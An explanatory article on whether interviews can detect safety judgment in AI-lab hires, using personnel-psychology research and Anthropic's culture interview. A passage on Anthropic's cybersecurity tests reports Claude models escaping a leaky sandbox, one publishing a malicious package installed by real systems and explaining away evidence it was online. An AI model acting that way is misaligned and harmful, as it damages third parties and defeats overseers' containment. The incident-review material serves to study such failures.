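# Can hiring detect safety judgment when candidates are coached to show it?

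## What AI labs ask candidates about safety

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, try to hire people with safety judgment, which is the ability to notice a risk and weigh it soundly, and the willingness to act on the conclusion even when doing so is against their own interests. Labs look for it largely in interviews about values and ethical dilemmas, and some candidates now pay for coaching beforehand. Most of what is known about whether such interviews work comes from personnel psychology, the study of how organisations choose and assess staff, and very little comes from AI labs.

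In August 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked an applicant how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. The applicant spoke anonymously for fear of hurting their chances of getting other jobs.

### Anthropic's culture interview

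The question comes up in Anthropic's "culture interview", a conversation about values that every candidate has with an employee nominated for the task. Interviewers need at least 30 days at the company and several stages of training in its culture, according to Meyer's *Mission as Management*, a blog post that draws partly on a TIME profile of Anthropic. The recruiting vendor MokaHR attributes the same rule to Nick Lewis, who leads part of Anthropic's recruiting.

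Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and 5,300 around the time of its stock-market listing in November, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). More than half the staff had therefore joined within about nine months, so some of the people judging whether newcomers believe in the mission are probably new themselves.

Anthropic candidates face up to five rounds of interviews and tests, and failing the culture interview all but ends their chances, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, a short summary of a Bloomberg Businessweek feature. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" and says interviewers will ask applicants what motivates them, but it does not mention a culture interview by name. Anthropic lets people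 apply again after 12 months but gives no feedback on interviews, so applicants who want to know what went wrong have to rely on anonymous posts and coaches.

People who have sat the interview remember the question about stock differently. Some told Axios it was about an outright crash, while others recalled a more general question about safety trade-offs that could affect revenue. A former employee said that interviewers work from suggested questions, not a full script, which could explain the difference. Meyer relays another version from the TIME profile, in which interviewers ask whether the candidate would be willing to lose the value of their stock if Anthropic decided not to release models because it could not guarantee that they were safe.

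These versions differ in substance as well as wording. A person can be willing to lose money and still feel awful about it. Losing some revenue is also a smaller sacrifice than withholding some models, which is smaller than giving up on AI altogether. Two candidates with identical views could leave different impressions if they were asked different versions.

Accounts also conflict on when the question was added. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, indicate that candidates were already being asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, said in a video from about 2024 that the company had held a culture interview "since day one". These accounts are compatible if the question was added to an existing interview, and if the former employees left before then or never used it. In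 any case, candidates could read about the question well before Axios reported on it.

Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. The press has covered this question less than the stock one, but it gives interviewers more to ask about, because a real episode has dates, colleagues and an outcome.

The fullest descriptions of the interview come from companies that sell preparation for it, which have an obvious interest in making it sound hard. The mock-interview platform interviewing.io publishes *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a guide that also advertises coaching by Anthropic engineers. According to the guide, Anthropic's recruiters say the values round is where most candidates fail. That could mean that most people who reach the round fail it, or only that more candidates drop out there than at any other stage. The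 guide gives no figures for either reading, and later says "many" instead of "most". Exponent, which also sells interview preparation, warns in its *Anthropic Culture Guide* that candidates can pass the technical rounds and still lose the job on culture fit.

Interviewing.io sells interview coaching, and its description of the round is more useful than the failure rate it gives. It says that the round lasts an hour, that non-technical staff run it, and that several people compared it to a therapy session. Interviewers want to hear about times when candidates' values were tested, when they pushed back on something, or when they changed their mind about a strongly held belief. They also pose ethical problems with no clean answer, and they follow up on how the candidate felt as much as on what happened. Interviewing.io says enthusiasm for the company counts for little and thoughtful disagreement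 is received better than agreement. This is consistent with a feature by Bloomberg, which had no coaching to sell. According to The Decoder's summary of the feature, Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company.

*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) quotes a Blind post by a candidate who tried to be candid in an interview. The candidate told the interviewer that they "would not be happy if the stock went to 0" and that they wanted to do good while building a business that lasts. They wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

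This is a single anonymous post, and the writer was guessing at another person's reaction. But if the guess was right, an interviewer who marks a candidate down for admitting they would be unhappy to lose their savings would be favouring the wrong person. Nearly anyone would be unhappy about that, and a candidate who says so but would back the decision anyway has the disposition a lab should want. One who denies it is either very unusual or saying what will help them get the job.

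### Why a lab would screen for safety

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. A company that believes this has reason to care about who trains and tests its models.

Hiring for safety judgment matters more as the company grows. According to Fortune, chief executive Dario Amodei can hardly weigh in on every technical and product decision any more. The people the company hires make the decisions he doesn't see. He says he spends a third to 40% of his time on culture, but three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

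Then there is money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) carried a report, from one unnamed source, that Amodei was concerned about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. The sums are large enough to make that plausible. In August Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, and at the November listing the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million. (Early employees with enormous holdings pull that average up, so a recent hire should not expect anything like it.)

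The reported worry about people coming for the pay drew some mockery. The Next Web quoted the engineer Gergely Orosz, who pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, so the complaint sounds odd coming from Anthropic. Orosz has a point, but the high pay also makes screening necessary. It attracts people who would join any employer offering as much, and their applications look like everyone else's.

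Employees' motives were mixed in Anthropic's early years too. Ivan Vendrov joined in late 2022, when the company had about forty staff. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), which he reconstructed from memory, a colleague announces over lunch that everyone is there because they worry about existential risk. Another replies that some of them just think the technology is cool. Vendrov also recalls a recruiter inviting him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as the founders had done. He said yes without knowing whether the job offer depended on it. Such a pledge costs the candidate money if they keep it, but when they don't know whether the offer depends on it, agreeing is as much evidence of wanting the job as of generosity.

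Anthropic has also tried to shape who applies. Amodei told TIME's *The Leadership Brief* that matching employees' charitable donations tends to attract people who care about public benefit, because they see the stock grant as a better deal.

However, commitment to a company's mission differs from safety judgment. In the stock question, management has already recognised the danger and stopped, so the employee only has to accept the decision. The reverse case, in which an employee sees a danger and management carries on, is much harder. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety concerns in September 2026, warning that the company was reckless to continue developing advanced AI. In November he spoke to demonstrators outside its headquarters who were calling for a slowdown. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider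 Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

An interview that selects people who trust the leadership to decide might turn away those who would challenge it. Even people who disagree with Coxon and Adler can see this problem, and Meyer, who admires Anthropic's culture, lists insularity first among its risks. There is some evidence against this concern. If interviewers do welcome criticism, as Bloomberg and the coaching sellers both suggest, they are looking for more than loyalty. Coxon also presumably passed a culture interview, since every candidate has one. Still, it is easier to welcome disagreement from an applicant than from an engineer who wants to delay a launch.

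### Interviews for AI safety roles elsewhere

Interviews for AI safety jobs follow no common standard, according to Yong and Joseph, who offer free advice to candidates on the forum LessWrong. Yong is a machine-learning researcher, and Joseph manages research programs at Constellation, a nonprofit that runs AI safety fellowships. Some organisations devote one or two rounds to safety and others the whole process, and teams within one organisation may differ. Anthropic's process therefore can't be taken as a guide to what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Safe Superintelligence or the government AI institutes ask.

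The questions Yong and Joseph describe are mostly about research. An interviewer might ask how the candidate would design an evaluation to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide other aims. The question may have no correct answer, and the team wants to see whether the candidate restates the problem, identifies what they would need to know, proposes a concrete first step and says what they are unsure of. Interviewers also ask which alignment problems are most neglected, or what the candidate would do differently in a past project. They may push back on the answers to see whether the candidate holds firm against a weak objection and gives way to a good one.

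Interviewers can use questions like these to learn how well a candidate understands and weighs a risk, but they learn much less about whether the candidate would speak up when it was awkward. One sample question is what experiments would show whether a model has internalised a value or only learned to perform it, and interviewers face the same problem with candidates.

### The terms that personnel psychologists use

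A *behavioral question* is about what the candidate did in a past situation. Anthropic's request for a moral quandary is an example. A *situational question* is about what the candidate would do in a hypothetical situation, such as "You find a flaw in a safety test the night before a launch. What do you do?" The stock question is also hypothetical, but the version Axios reported prompts the candidate to describe a feeling. To make it properly situational, the interviewer would have to ask what the candidate would do, such as whether they would stay at the company or argue for reversing the decision.

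In a *structured interview*, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. On a question about a past risk, a candidate might score 1 for noticing nothing, 3 for mentioning the risk to a friend, and 5 for taking it to someone with the authority to act and accepting the delay that followed. Anthropic's culture interview is partly structured. Every candidate gets one and the interviewers are trained, but the questions are only suggested, and Axios does not mention a scoring scale.

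The *criterion* is the later conduct or performance that a selection method is meant to predict. *Validity* is the correlation between selection scores and that criterion, running from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a lab scores 200 people at interview, hires them all, and two years later has independent reviewers rate how each person handled a real safety problem. Those ratings are the criterion. If the validity is 0, a person from the top half at interview has a 50% chance of being in the top half of the ratings. Assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance is about 60% at a validity of 0.3 and about 67% at 0.5, so even a method with respectable validity will misjudge many individuals.

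*Impression management* is any effort by a candidate to shape how the interviewer sees them, whether honest or deceptive. Choosing the most serious of three true stories is an honest example. *Faking* is deceptive impression management, which includes exaggerating, inventing or hiding experiences and views. For example, a candidate might claim to have formally opposed a launch when they only complained about it over lunch. *Coaching* is preparation with another person or an AI system to improve a candidate's performance. A former interviewer might listen to a practice answer and suggest saying more about how the episode felt. Coaching need not involve faking, since that suggestion may just help a nervous candidate tell a true story well.

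Anthropic draws a similar line. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) encourages applicants to practise their answers with Claude and suggests asking it what the company values in candidates. It forbids AI help in live interviews unless Anthropic has said otherwise, and it forbids using Claude to create experiences the applicant never had. This distinction between coaching and faking works well enough for the moral quandary, where the candidate makes factual claims that a former colleague might dispute. With the stock question, the candidate only has to profess an attitude, which nobody else can check.

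### When candidates know the wanted answer

The central difficulty for all such interviews is that candidates who know which answer the interviewer wants can easily give it. Someone who came for the stock has every reason to say the same thing as someone who would truly accept losing it, because they need to give that answer to get the stock.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates would really accept the loss, and all 30 say so. Before the question is widely known, one in five of the other 70 also says so, which makes 14 people. The interviewer hears the wanted answer 44 times, and 68% of those answers are sincere. Once the question circulates, nine in ten of the 70 give the wanted answer. The interviewer then hears it 93 times, and only 32% of those answers are sincere. Since 30% of all the candidates would accept the loss, the interviewer learns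 almost nothing by asking.

A values question can still measure conviction after somebody posts it on Blind, because some candidates never look there and others will not lie even when they know it would help them, as the writer on Blind apparently would not. The website The State of AI therefore goes a little too far when it argues that such a question stops measuring conviction as soon as it is posted. The question's value depends on how many candidates fall into those two groups, and the example above assumes that number.

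Anthropic could try to make the answer it wants harder to guess. If interviewers do prefer doubt to enthusiasm, a naive flatterer will get it wrong. But this helps only until somebody explains the preference, and interviewing.io already does. It advises candidates to be skeptical and to come with disagreements with Amodei, and it describes unrehearsed answers as messy, personal, and perhaps starting in the wrong place. Although this may reassure sincere candidates, insincere ones can use the description to fake an unrehearsed answer.

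The promise is even easier to make if the candidate doubts they will ever have to keep it. In a passage quoted by Fore, Amodei wrote at the end of November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he also called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Earlier that year, according to Meyer, the company dropped a binding commitment to pause if it could not guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. A candidate who has followed the news can readily agree to lose everything in an event they consider unlikely. Coxon, by contrast, gave up his stock when he resigned, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

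## Defining safety judgment so that it can be measured

Someone who would give up their stock for the sake of safety can still be a poor judge of danger. They may overlook a fault in a test, or see it and think it trivial. A lab that wants to hire for safety judgment therefore has to describe what people with that judgment do at work, in enough detail that two observers would rate the same engineer similarly.

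### The parts of safety judgment

One way to observe safety judgment is to follow how an employee handles a hazard from start to finish. The employee has to notice the hazard, estimate how serious it is, choose a proportionate response, and carry it out under pressure from a deadline or a manager.

Noticing, estimating and choosing are mostly abilities, which training improves and a test can measure fairly directly. Carrying out the response depends mostly on disposition. Almost every engineer can write a message saying that a launch should wait, but some would never send it. The distinction is not sharp, since people who badly want a run to succeed may also be slower to notice what is wrong with it.

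Agreeing with a lab's mission is separate from safety judgment. Someone who believes that advanced AI may end in catastrophe can still miss an open network connection, while a colleague who thinks that fear is overblown catches it because they are careful about networks. Belief in the mission may give someone a reason to speak up, but it may also lead them to keep quiet if they think the world is safer when their lab stays ahead.

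Researchers in industrial safety make a similar division. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), which combines the results of 90 studies, treats safety knowledge (knowing how to do the work safely) and safety motivation (being willing to make the effort) as the direct personal causes of safe behavior. It also separates compliance with mandatory safety rules from participation, or voluntary safety behavior. Participation resembles *contextual performance*, the psychologists' term for voluntary conduct beyond assigned tasks that helps colleagues or the organization. An earlier study by Griffin and Neal found that motivation was more closely related to participation, and knowledge to compliance.

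Raising a danger that no rule mentions is closer to participation, which suggests that labs should care a good deal about motivation. But knowledge probably matters more in an AI lab than the comparison with steelworkers implies. Steelworkers mostly face hazards already covered by rules, while an AI engineer may be the first person to see a hazard.

### Collecting critical incidents

Psychologists often use the critical-incident technique to define a vague quality in terms of observable conduct. Flanagan described it in *The critical incident technique* (1954), after wartime work on selecting aircrews. It is a form of job analysis, the study of what a job requires, and it relies on accounts of particular events instead of general opinions.

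1. State the purpose of the job, so that everyone agrees on what counts as doing it well. For an engineer who tests models, this might be "find out what the model can do without letting the test cause harm".
2. Ask people who have seen the work up close for occasions when somebody handled a risk notably well or badly. Each account should cover what led up to the event, what the person did, and what came of it. "She's very safety-minded" is no use.
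3. Sort the incidents by the conduct they have in common. Some will be about noticing, others about speaking up, and a few may fit no category that the lab had thought of.
4. Turn the incidents into interview questions, and write sample answers for each score.
5. Try the questions out, and drop those that confuse people or that everyone answers alike.

*Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) describes this process from start to finish for interviews about teamwork on a Canadian MBA course. Four second-year students collected 24 incidents and developed 16 questions from them. Each question had a behavioral version ("What did you do?") and a situational one ("What would you do?"), with sample answers worth 5, 3 and 1 points. After a trial on 31 other students, nine questions remained.

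*The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* says the technique captures employees' own interpretations of their work. That is a strength in most jobs, but it can miss risks, because employees can't describe a hazard that nobody noticed. A lab should therefore also draw on written investigations of failures.

### An example from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published one such investigation, covering four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside partner had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package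 on PyPI, a public site where Python programmers download code, and 15 real systems installed it.

Neither company knew about the misconfiguration until a review in July found it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Nobody in that account sees the open connection and ignores it, so the engineer in this example is invented. Suppose she is 20 hours into a run (the real ones took between 10 and 34 hours) and sees in the logs that the test machine has downloaded a file from what looks like a public address.

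Noticing the problem is harder than it sounds. Test environments often contain realistic details, so a website that looks real may not be, and the engineer's paperwork describes the machine as sealed. She could make either of two mistakes found in the models' transcripts. Mythos 5 explained away the evidence that it was on the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise.

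What Anthropic did once it had evidence helps to define a good response. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access, identified three incidents the next day, and notified its partner and the affected organisations the following Monday. From these facts, a lab could write a scale like this one:

| Part | Good (5) | Middling (3) | Poor (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees that the download conflicts with the paperwork and checks the connection | Finds the download odd and makes a note to look into it later | Trusts the paperwork and reads on |
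| Estimating | Asks what the model could have reached and whether other runs share the fault | Treats it as a fault in this run only | Assumes that anything the model can reach is part of the test |
| Choosing | Plans to stop every run that may share the fault, keep the logs and restart after a check | Plans to ask the partner and let the run continue meanwhile | Plans to let the run finish, or to demand an indefinite halt to all the lab's testing |
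| Carrying out | Stops the runs, tells someone with authority that day and accepts the delay | Mentions it to a colleague, or gives way at the first objection | Does nothing and tells nobody |

The lab should keep the four scores separate. An engineer who spots the fault, assesses it correctly, knows what to do and then does nothing would score 5, 5, 5 and 1. Her average of 4 would hide the fact that she left the model connected to the internet.

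In Anthropic's account, no manager presses an engineer to carry on, so the question writer has to take that pressure from other incidents. For example, the results might be due before a release, and a new run would take two days. Without such pressure, nearly every candidate will say they would stop. Klehe and Latham gave each of their situational questions a dilemma with no evident right answer for much the same reason.

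### Best behavior and everyday behavior

Even a well-written question may measure the wrong thing. Psychologists distinguish *maximum performance* from *typical performance*. Maximum performance is how well people do when they know someone is evaluating them, have been told to try hard, and only have to keep it up briefly. Typical performance is what they do over a long period when none of these conditions applies. Almost everyone makes an effort under maximum conditions, so the remaining differences come mainly from ability. Typical performance also depends on what people choose to do.

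A job interview tests maximum performance, because candidates know that someone is judging them, want to do well, and have to sustain the effort for only about an hour. Safety depends much more on typical performance, such as whether an engineer reads the logs properly when nobody would find out if she skipped them.

Klehe and Latham compared the two in *What would you do really or ideally?* (2006), the study for which they developed the teamwork interviews. They interviewed 79 incoming MBA students, and about four months later classmates anonymously rated each student's teamwork. They measured maximum performance in a one-week project that counted for a quarter of a course grade, during which the instructor reminded students that classmates were assessing their teamwork. They measured typical performance by having other classmates rate the students' conduct in study groups over the whole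 term. The students did not know during the term that they would be rated on this.

The 2008 paper adds two written tests of ability, which more of the students took. One was a multiple-choice test of knowledge about teamwork, and the other asked students to rate strategies for handling awkward situations. The correlations were:

| Measure | Typical performance | Maximum performance |
|---|---|---|
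| Situational questions | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Behavioral questions | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Knowledge test | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Test of practical judgment | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Both kinds of interview predicted people's everyday teamwork better than their teamwork when on their best behavior, though one might expect the opposite from such an artificial setting. Klehe and Latham argue that this happened because their questions were about choices and so measured motivation more than skill. In their statistical model, ability predicted both everyday and best-behavior performance, while motivation predicted only everyday performance.

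This is encouraging for labs, but the interviews did not affect whether the students got their places. The students took them seriously, but they had far less reason to embellish than a candidate whose answers may decide whether they get a job at Anthropic. The study was also small, and teamwork on an MBA course is quite different from reporting a fault that could delay a launch.

Results are more mixed when people take the role of job applicants. In *Empirical Assessment of Typical versus Maximal Responding in Behavior Description Interviews* (2020), 109 participants interviewed for a retail position and answered a question about a time when they had dealt with a difficult person. About half the answers reflected what the person typically did and the other half were closer to their best, so an interviewer who hears one good answer doesn't know which it reflects.

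The difference matters because the two kinds of performance are only loosely related. Their correlation among the MBA students was 0.34. If both sets of ratings followed a bell curve, a student in the top half during the project week would have had about a 61% chance of being in the top half over the term. Anthropic's question about a moral quandary invites candidates to pick a memorable episode, and most will pick one that makes them look good. Asking about the last time they delayed work over a risk, however minor, would probably reveal more about their habits.

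### Personality and safe conduct

Since carrying out a response depends so much on disposition, a lab might give candidates a personality test. *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) found that agreeable and conscientious people behaved unsafely less often, while extraverted and neurotic people did so more often. Agreeableness explained the most variation in unsafe behavior, and openness to experience was unrelated to it. Sensation seeking, one component of extraversion, was more strongly related to unsafe behavior than extraversion as a whole.

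Personality appears to affect accidents indirectly. Beus and colleagues found that its link to accidents runs through behavior, and that employees' perceptions of their workplace's safety climate explained more of that behavior than their traits did. Christian and colleagues found that safety knowledge and safety motivation were most strongly related to safe behavior. A lab that can measure knowledge and motivation directly has less need to infer them from personality traits.

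These findings may not carry over well to AI labs. The 90 studies in the 2009 analysis cover groups such as coal miners, Swedish fishermen, hospital staff and hairdressers. In many of them, workers reported both their own traits or attitudes and their own safety record in the same survey, so people who like to think of themselves as careful will describe themselves that way on both measures. The group closest to lab staff is the 190 engineering and occupational safety students whom Henning et al. surveyed in a 2008 study, *The influence of individual differences on organizational safety attitudes*. Agreeableness, conscientiousness, fatalism and a habit of focusing on preventing losses were each related to all six safety attitudes the study examined. But what a student thinks about safety procedures is weaker evidence than what an engineer does about them.

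Agreeableness calls for the most caution. An agreeable person on a building site follows the rules and looks out for others, but the hard case in an AI lab is contradicting a manager, and agreeable people tend to dislike conflict. Neuroticism raises a similar difficulty. Christian and colleagues expected its effects to be weak because anxious people may cope badly with threats but also sense danger sooner. If so, neuroticism helps people notice danger but makes them worse at carrying out a response, and a single correlation with "safety" would hide both effects.

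### Choosing what to predict

Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue that a selection method predicts well when it measures the same thing as the criterion. In one of their examples, tests of how medical school applicants would handle interpersonal situations predicted performance at schools that emphasised patient care, but not at schools that emphasised basic science. But they also cite an analysis in which matching specific mental abilities to the tasks of a job made little difference, possibly because the performance ratings were too broad to reveal a difference.

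By this reasoning, the question about Anthropic's stock reasonably matches one criterion, whether employees accept a costly decision that management has already made, but it has little in common with spotting an open network connection.

Interview scores can also match later performance ratings for the wrong reason. Hough and Oswald point out that likability can raise both. If interviewers favored candidates who spoke warmly about the mission, and managers favored the same people at review time, the lab would find that its culture interview had good validity, even though neither the interview nor the review had measured safety judgment.

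Serious accidents are too rare to be a useful criterion, although they seem more objective. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which it broke into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. These were acts of models, not staff, but they illustrate how seldom a hazard leads to measurable harm. Harm can also stay hidden for months. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August.

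Suppose that 1% of a lab's engineers cause a serious incident within two years of joining. Out of 200 hires, two would do so on average, and there is a 13% chance that none would. Now suppose that the lab's interview has a correlation of 0.3 with how prone people are to causing incidents. Because incidents are so rare, its correlation with the incidents themselves would be only about 0.08 (again assuming bell curves), which is too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. Incidents also depend on luck, since a careful engineer may inherit a faulty system that a careless one never works on.

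Christian and colleagues recommend treating behavior as a criterion separate from accidents, because behavior is more directly tied to the person and easier to predict. For the engineer in the example, a lab could record whether she checks that a test machine is sealed before each run, how soon she reports faults, and what she does when someone objects.

A lab that counted only missed hazards would favor people who object to everything. Suppose something looks slightly wrong on 100 occasions, and 10 of them are real hazards. One engineer stops work every time, so she catches all 10 hazards but causes 90 needless halts. Another stops work 14 times, catching nine hazards and causing five needless halts. The second engineer is the better hire unless missing one hazard is worse than 85 needless halts. Missing a formatting error in a report is clearly not that bad, but missing a model's attack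 on real companies might be. The lab has to decide how to weigh the two errors for each kind of hazard before it scores anyone, because otherwise each interviewer will apply their own weights.

Needless halts can harm safety as well as output. Anthropic runs cybersecurity tests to learn what a model can do before releasing it, so an engineer who repeatedly stops them without good reason leaves the company knowing less. During these tests, the company doesn't use the cyber classifiers that block dangerous requests in its public products, because they raise too many flags. Dismissing warnings too readily is equally an error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers in some cases dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer than they should have been. Anthropic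 is now making warnings harder to dismiss and trying to make them more accurate.

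## Running a structured interview and how well it predicts

Once a lab has collected incidents and agreed on what good and bad responses look like, it can build an interview around them. Interviews vary in how structured they are, so two labs could both claim to run structured interviews that have little in common. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) discusses 15 features that make an interview more structured, and the interviews in the research it reviewed had about six of them on average.

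### The procedure

A lab that wanted most of the benefit would do roughly the following.

1. Write the questions from the job analysis, so that each is about a situation the new employee might really face.
2. Ask every candidate the same questions, and agree on follow-up questions in advance. "What happened next?" is a good one because it doesn't hint at the right answer.
3. Give interviewers a scale for each question, with a sample answer beside every score.
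4. Have at least two trained interviewers hear the answers. Each takes notes and scores every answer alone, instead of forming one overall impression at the end.
5. Compare scores only after everyone has written theirs down, and combine them by a rule fixed beforehand.

The evidence is clearest for rating scales. Taylor and Small pooled 19 studies of interviews with behavioral questions and found an average validity of 0.35 when interviewers had scales with sample answers and 0.26 when they did not. According to Levashina and colleagues, another study found that experts in the job rated answers no better than novices when both used such scales. Non-technical staff reportedly run Anthropic's culture interview, and they may do it well if someone with technical knowledge has written the sample answers.

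Interviewers score alone because if one announces that the candidate was wonderful, the other's score is no longer independent. Researchers have rarely studied this rule. Only 4% of the 104 interviews that Levashina and colleagues analysed barred interviewers from discussing candidates between interviews.

Small talk should be short or the same for everyone. In one study, the impressions interviewers formed while putting candidates at ease, before asking any interview questions, were related to both mock interview scores and real job offers.

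### Two sample questions

A behavioral question about safety might be, "Tell me about the last time you held up a piece of work because of a risk. What did you do, and how did other people react?"

A situational question needs a dilemma. When Latham and colleagues developed the format in 1980, they asked sawmill workers to choose between going to work and looking after a sick relative. For a lab, the question might be: "You are testing a model due out on Friday. On Wednesday, one run suggests that it can do something dangerous that it failed to do in nine other runs. Your manager thinks the run was a fluke. Repeating the tests would tie up computers that a colleague needs for a different safety test. What do you do?"

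The colleague's test supplies the dilemma.

| Score | Behavioral question, scored for carrying out a response | Situational question, scored for choosing a response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Took the concern to someone with authority, held out against a weak objection and accepted a real cost | Looks for a quick check, tells whoever decides on the release what is still unknown, and weighs a delay against the loss of the colleague's test |
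| 4 | Took it to someone with authority and got a delay, but met no resistance | Argues well for a delay but ignores the colleague's test |
| 3 | Took it to someone with authority and gave way at the first weak objection | Asks the manager to think again and leaves it there |
| 2 | Mentioned it to a colleague and did no more | Notes the odd run in the final report and carries on |
| 1 | Told nobody, or cannot think of an occasion | Ignores the run, or demands an indefinite halt without trying to find out whether the result is real |

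Each question leaves out part of safety judgment. The situational question tells the candidate about the hazard, so interviewers can't learn whether the candidate would have noticed the odd run. They also hear only what the candidate intends to do. The behavioral question covers something the candidate claims to have done, but the score depends partly on luck. Someone who has only worked for reasonable managers has never had to hold out against a manager, so they cannot score 5. A lab could ask such a candidate for an example from outside work, which applicants with short careers often give anyway.

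### What the two types of question measure

Behavioral questions predict job performance slightly better on average than situational questions. In two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), behavioral questions had a validity of 0.31, compared with 0.25 and 0.26 for situational questions, before statistical corrections. Interviewers agree with each other about equally on both types.

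The gap may be wider in complex jobs, which would include most technical jobs at an AI lab. In one of these meta-analyses, the validity of situational questions fell from 0.27 in simple jobs to 0.18 in complex ones, while the validity of behavioral questions hardly changed. In the other, both types did somewhat worse in complex jobs. Among Klehe and Latham's MBA students, however, situational questions predicted everyday teamwork slightly better than behavioral ones did.

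One possible explanation is that Klehe and Latham's questions all contained dilemmas. Many researchers have used situational questions without dilemmas, and Levashina and colleagues suggest that these may test what candidates know, while questions with a dilemma test what they intend to do. If so, a lab that asks "How should an engineer respond to a failed safety test?" is testing what candidates know. When Levashina and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested this idea or the related assumption that a dilemma makes answers harder to fake.

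Situational and behavioral questions tend to measure different things, even when researchers write them to assess the same quality. Most studies link situational questions to job knowledge or mental ability, and behavioral questions to experience and perhaps some personality traits, though one study found the reverse for mental ability. Using both is therefore sensible, although studies disagree on which adds more to the other.

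A less welcome explanation for the success of situational questions is that they reward skill at working out what quality a question is meant to assess. Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues measured this skill, called the ability to identify criteria, in people who took a practice interview and whose current supervisors rated their work. People with more of it did better in the interview and got better ratings at work. When the researchers controlled for it, the interview predicted job performance significantly less well.

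In many jobs this is not a problem, because an employee who can tell what a customer or manager wants will often do better work. It is more troubling for safety, because an engineer who can tell what the manager wants to hear may be the one who agrees that a dangerous run was a fluke.

### How well structured interviews predict job performance

The most prominent recent estimate of the validity of structured interviews is 0.42. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) calculated it in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* by reanalysing earlier research on a wide range of selection methods. Structured interviews had the highest validity, ahead of work samples and tests of mental ability. The estimate for unstructured interviews was 0.19.

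At a validity of 0.42, a candidate who scores in the top half at interview has about a 64% chance of being in the top half on the job, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve. At 0.19 the chance is about 56%, not much better than the 50% expected from picking at random.

The validity of structured interviews varies widely around the average. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.19 between settings and estimates that 80% of structured interviews have a validity between 0.18 and 0.66. One in ten therefore falls below 0.18, and a lab using one of those would do about as well with an average unstructured interview.

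Some of this variation comes from how carefully organisations design their interviews. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews* (2023), suggest several other causes:

- **Wording.** Some questions don't make clear whether they are about typical or maximum performance.
- **Mental load.** To answer a behavioral question, candidates have to understand it, search their memory, compare episodes, recall the details of one and turn it into a story, all within moments. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest leading them through it in small steps, as lawyers do with witnesses.
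- **Speaking ability.** A lively talker can outshine a better accountant who seems a little distant.

Speaking ability is a particular concern in an interview about values. Someone who reads test logs carefully may describe a moral dilemma in three flat sentences. Interviewing.io compares Anthropic's interview to a therapy session, which suggests that people who talk easily about their feelings have an advantage there. There is no obvious reason they would be better at spotting a fault.

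### Why earlier estimates were higher

For more than twenty years, the standard validity estimate for structured interviews was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. The revision to 0.42 stems mostly from a statistical problem called range restriction.

Suppose a lab interviews 100 people and hires the 20 with the highest scores. It can measure how well those 20 perform, but not how the other 80 would have performed. The 20 hires all scored well, so the differences between their scores are small and predict little about their performance. If the interview had a validity of 0.42 among all 100 applicants, the correlation among the 20 hires would be only about 0.21 (again assuming bell curves). Researchers therefore have to adjust the correlation among hires upwards to estimate how well the interview sorts applicants.

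The adjustment is right for this lab, but in about 80% of studies of selection methods, researchers test people who already have the job and whom the employer chose in some other way. Their interview scores vary nearly as much as applicants' would, so Sackett and colleagues calculate that the correction should usually be below 10%. It should be larger when the employer hired a very small share of applicants using a method that closely resembles the new interview.

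The figure of 0.51 came from a meta-analysis published in 1994, which had information on range restriction for only 14 of its 245 studies. Its authors applied the average correction from those 14 to all the others. The figures for structured interviews changed as follows:

1. The average correlation in the studies was 0.28.
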